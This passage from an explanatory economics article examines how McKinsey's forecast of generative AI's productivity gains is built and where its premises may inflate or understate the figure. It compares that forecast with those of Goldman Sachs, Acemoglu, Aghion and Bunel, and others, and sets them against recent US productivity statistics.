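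The automation totals below are calculated from McKinsey's growth rates, with the workforce held constant. McKinsey doesn't publish them. Growth of 3.4 percent a year for 18 years raises output by about 83 percent, so by 2040 machines would have to do work equal to about 83 percent of everything people did in 2022. Growth of 0.5 percent a year raises output by about 9 percent. If the ends of the two published ranges come from the same model runs, generative AI accounts for about 18 of the 83 percentage points and 2 of the 9.

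The average of 83 and 9 percent is 46 percent, which fits a midpoint scenario that reaches half in 2045. The productivity range and the adoption range are therefore nearly the same forecast in different units. The 3.4 percent and 0.6 percent estimates both depend on machines doing half of today's work by 2030, so doubts about that timing apply to both.

The 2017 estimate of 0.8 to 1.4 percent a year covered about 50 years, so it can't be compared directly with the newer range. At those rates, output would grow by about 49 to 100 percent over 50 years. The early scenario from 2023 reaches most of that 100 percent increase in 18 years.

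The shorter period also explains why the low end fell from 0.8 to 0.5 percent even though McKinsey now expected automation sooner. The years to 2040 cover mainly the slow start of the adoption curve in the late scenario, but include the steep part in the early one.

### What a freed hour is worth

The formula depends on several premises, and they don't all push the result in the same direction.

McKinsey assumes that displaced workers find other work and are as productive there as workers were in 2022. In the invented country, if the 200 displaced people produce only $50,000 each in their new jobs, GDP rises to $110 million and yearly growth drops to about 0.5 percent. If none of them works again, GDP stays at $100 million, but output per remaining worker rises to $125,000. Labor productivity then grows faster than in McKinsey's case, even though a fifth of the workforce is idle. High productivity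 growth therefore wouldn't prove that displaced workers had found equally productive jobs.

Ramírez and colleagues offer some support for the premise behind the estimate. They expect roughly 60 percent of growing US employment to be in the best-paid two-fifths of the wage scale, and people who reach those jobs would probably produce more than before. But about 85 percent of growing jobs require credentials or certifications, and almost half of the workers who have to move may face what MGI calls an "unpaved pathway." The premise therefore looks optimistic and the growth estimate too high.

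McKinsey also assumes that machines do the work no better and no faster than people, which makes the estimate too low. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Productivity and Labor* (2026) reviews experiments in writing, customer support, software development, accounting, law and translation. In these experiments, AI cut the time per task by 15 percent to more than 50 percent, often with better quality. McKinsey's figure already includes some of that saved time as automated hours, but it excludes the better quality and the time saved on activities that still need a person.

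Part of the benefit would not appear in GDP. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates the US consumer surplus from generative AI, the value to users beyond what they pay, at $172 billion a year.

The effect of assuming fixed wages and prices is harder to judge. When machines make a service cheap, people may buy more of it, which adds to output. But they may also spend the savings on things that machines can't do. The automated part of the economy then shrinks as a share of GDP and adds less to average productivity growth.

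Alexander Arnon of the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, includes such shifts in his forecast, *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025). He projects that AI's boost to productivity growth will be strongest in the early 2030s and then fade to a permanent effect of less than 0.04 percentage points a year. McKinsey values an hour freed in 2040 the same as an average hour in 2022, so its estimate doesn't include this fade and is probably too high as a result.

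McKinsey's premise about cost may inflate the result more than any other. McKinsey uses the price of a machine to estimate when employers will buy it, but doesn't appear to subtract that price from the gain. Suppose a robot that costs $35 an hour replaces a worker paid $40 an hour, and she moves to another job at the same pay. McKinsey's method adds the whole output of her new job to GDP, but the economy has used $35 worth of equipment, electricity and maintenance to free each hour of her time, which cancels most of the gain. The method also leaves out the cost of the tools and workplace she will need in the new job.

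### McKinsey's own test of costs

McKinsey's *The AI Value Curve*, published in October 2026, does subtract running costs. It compares what employers pay for selected tasks with the cost of using AI for them, including the human time spent on review and rework. EconoTimes' *McKinsey Models $850 Billion Cut to AI Work Value Under Higher Costs* (2026) reports that using AI wherever it is cheaper would be worth $2.52 trillion a year worldwide, but that this value would fall by 34 percent, to $1.67 trillion, if AI cost 30 percent more. IANS's *AI could create $2.5 trillion in annual value globally* (2026) reports that the US figure would fall from $960 billion to $640 billion. McKinsey used the higher cost to test its model, and does not predict a price rise or a gain in GDP.

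The size of the drop indicates roughly how large the costs are. If the value is the labor cost saved minus the cost of AI, a 30 percent rise in AI's cost can remove $850 billion only if AI initially costs at least $2.8 trillion a year, which is more than the $2.52 trillion left over. An estimate for the same tasks that ignored running costs would be more than twice as large.

The balance varies widely between occupations. Giving AI an hour of a chief executive's work saves about $20, but giving it an hour of a waiter's work loses about $2, according to ZDNet Korea's *AI에 일 맡기면…CEO는 시간당 20달러 아끼고 웨이터는 손해* (2026).

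EconoTimes' *McKinsey Estimates Human Review Makes Up Most Variable Costs* (2026) describes a McKinsey example from bank customer service in which human oversight makes up 70 to 75 percent of the variable running cost. Tokens, the units of text by which AI companies bill, make up 20 to 25 percent. Cheaper models would therefore cut that cost by no more than a quarter, even if tokens were free.

About 20 percent of respondents to McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) say operating costs have limited their organization's use of AI. The $2.52 trillion figure also leaves out spending on infrastructure, training and reorganization, which EconoTimes notes would reduce the net value further.

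In a larger McKinsey estimate, Yee and colleagues think the United States could gain $2.9 trillion a year by 2030. That figure also covers robots and assumes that organizations redesign whole workflows.

### Rival forecasts

Published forecasts of AI's effect on productivity differ by a factor of 20 or more. Part of the spread exists because some forecasts give labor productivity and others total factor productivity (TFP), and some give yearly rates and others ten-year totals.

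The investment bank Goldman Sachs published the best-known high forecast in 2023. Its *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027* estimates that generative AI would add 1.5 percentage points a year to US productivity growth, assuming widespread adoption over ten years. That is two and a half times the top of McKinsey's range, but it covers one rich country during the years of widespread adoption, while McKinsey's range is a global average that includes the slow early years. The two firms' global estimates are much closer. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI growth extended*, quotes Goldman's estimate that generative AI could eventually raise global GDP by 7 percent. McKinsey's rates would leave world output about 2 to 11 percent higher in 2040 than without generative AI.

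The best-known low forecast is by Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics at MIT. In a 2024 paper he multiplied four numbers, which the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets beside the inputs of other economists. In the invented $100 million economy, his calculation goes like this:

| Step | Acemoglu's input | Amount left |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI could affect | 20 percent of GDP | $20 million |
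| Tasks where using AI pays within ten years | 23 percent of those | $4.6 million |
| Labor's part of the value of those tasks | 53.5 percent | $2.46 million |
| Saving on that labor | 27 percent | $0.66 million |

In Acemoglu's calculation, the economy gains 0.66 percent over ten years, or about 0.07 percent a year. McKinsey's formula would give a much larger gain for the same automation. If machines fully took over 4.6 percent of the work, they would free 46 of the 1,000 workers, who would produce another $4.6 million elsewhere. Output would rise 4.6 percent over ten years, or about 0.45 percent a year, which is well inside McKinsey's range and seven times Acemoglu's result.

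Acemoglu and McKinsey differ less about how much work AI will take over than about what the change is worth. Acemoglu's estimate of 4.6 percent of tasks in ten years falls within McKinsey's implied range of 2 to 18 percent of work in 18 years. But he counts only the saving on each task, while McKinsey counts everything the freed worker goes on to produce. His figure of a 27 percent saving is more suitable for software that helps a worker than for software that replaces one.

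Other forecasters make the same choice as McKinsey. *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, uses an MIT finding that AI could automate 11.7 percent of the labor market to project 1.2 points of productivity growth a year for a decade. That is essentially 11.7 divided by ten, without subtracting the cost of the AI. With Acemoglu's figures for labor share and cost savings, the same 11.7 percent would add less than 0.2 points a year.

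Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel (2024) used Acemoglu's formula with larger inputs. They assumed that AI could affect tasks worth 60 percent of GDP, that using it would be profitable for half of those tasks, and that it would cut their cost by 40 percent. With a labor share of 57 percent, the productivity gain is 6.8 percent over ten years, about ten times Acemoglu's. The share of tasks that AI could affect makes the most difference, since raising it from 20 to 60 percent in Acemoglu's calculation would alone triple his result to 2 percent.

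Anton Korinek, Charles Jones and three colleagues (2026) used a similar formula for three scenarios up to 2030. AI raises TFP by 0.7 percent over six years in the modest scenario, 3.1 percent in the substantial one and 13.4 percent in the extreme one. Anthropic, which sells AI models, hosts their paper.

| Forecast | Measure | Total gain | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, generative AI only | Labor productivity, world | 2 to 11 percent by 2040 | 0.1 to 0.6 points |
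| Goldman Sachs | Labor productivity, US | About 16 percent over ten years | 1.5 points |
| Acemoglu | TFP | 0.66 percent over ten years | 0.07 points |
| Aghion and Bunel | TFP | 6.8 percent over ten years | 0.68 points |
| Arnon | Productivity and GDP, US | 1.5 percent by 2035 | 0.2 points at the peak in 2032 |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial scenario | TFP | 3.1 percent over six years | 0.51 points |

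The totals for McKinsey and Goldman Sachs are compounded from their yearly rates. The peak rate for Arnon comes from Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine. Cunningham also lists a 2025 forecast of 0.4 to 1.3 percent from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

A gain in TFP usually raises labor productivity by a larger percentage, because companies respond by investing in more equipment. Growth economists often estimate the labor productivity gain by dividing the TFP gain by labor's share of income. With a share of 60 percent, Acemoglu's forecast converts to about 0.1 percentage points of labor productivity growth a year, the bottom of McKinsey's range, and Aghion and Bunel's converts to about 1.1 points, nearly twice the top.

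Progress since 2024, including the rapid rise in GDPval scores, supports the higher assumptions about what AI can do. It is less clear how much of the work is worth automating, and McKinsey's cost analysis is a reason not to assume that most of it is.

### Measured productivity growth

US labor productivity outside farming grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). In manufacturing it grew by only 0.3 percent. Quarterly rates vary a lot, so the change over a full year is a better guide. That change was 2.1 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

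Productivity growth of 2.1 percent is not an acceleration, since the Bureau of Labor Statistics in March 2026 put average growth over the current business cycle at 2.2 percent, up from an earlier estimate of 2.0. That revision of 0.2 points is twice the low end of McKinsey's range for generative AI. An effect of 0.1 points a year would be too small to detect in these statistics, and even 0.6 points would take years to stand out.

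Economists disagree about how much of the growth to credit to AI. MS2Discovery's *AI as an Innovation*, the abstract of a talk at Wilfrid Laurier University in Canada, argues that AI's effect is already visible in the US figures. It attributes half of the 2 percent average growth from 2017 to 2024 to software and software research. But that category includes far more than AI, and most of the period was before ChatGPT's release.

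Reuters' *US third-quarter productivity rises at fastest pace in two years* (2026) linked a jump in US productivity in late 2025 to heavy business investment in AI. Such investment can raise output per hour before AI has automated any work, for example when companies build data centers.

The Next Web's *McKinsey’s new AI report argues the productivity payoff is real but conditional* cites a February 2026 study from the National Bureau of Economic Research in which 80 percent of companies actively using AI reported no effect on productivity. But Goldman Sachs did not expect AI to start lifting US GDP until 2027, so weak figures in 2026 don't contradict even the high forecast.

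The St. Louis Fed's survey of workers allows a rough check on this estimate. In August 2025, workers reported saving 1.6 percent of work hours. If they had turned all of that time into output at their usual rate, US productivity would have gained about 0.6 percent a year since the release of ChatGPT, which matches the top of McKinsey's global range.

That is close to the upper limit for the tools of the time. Research by the software company Workday, also cited by The Next Web, found that checking and correcting AI output takes up 37 to 40 percent of the time saved. If workers didn't subtract this time in their survey answers, the gain falls to between 0.3 and 0.4 percent a year, and it falls further if they didn't spend all of the remaining time on extra work.
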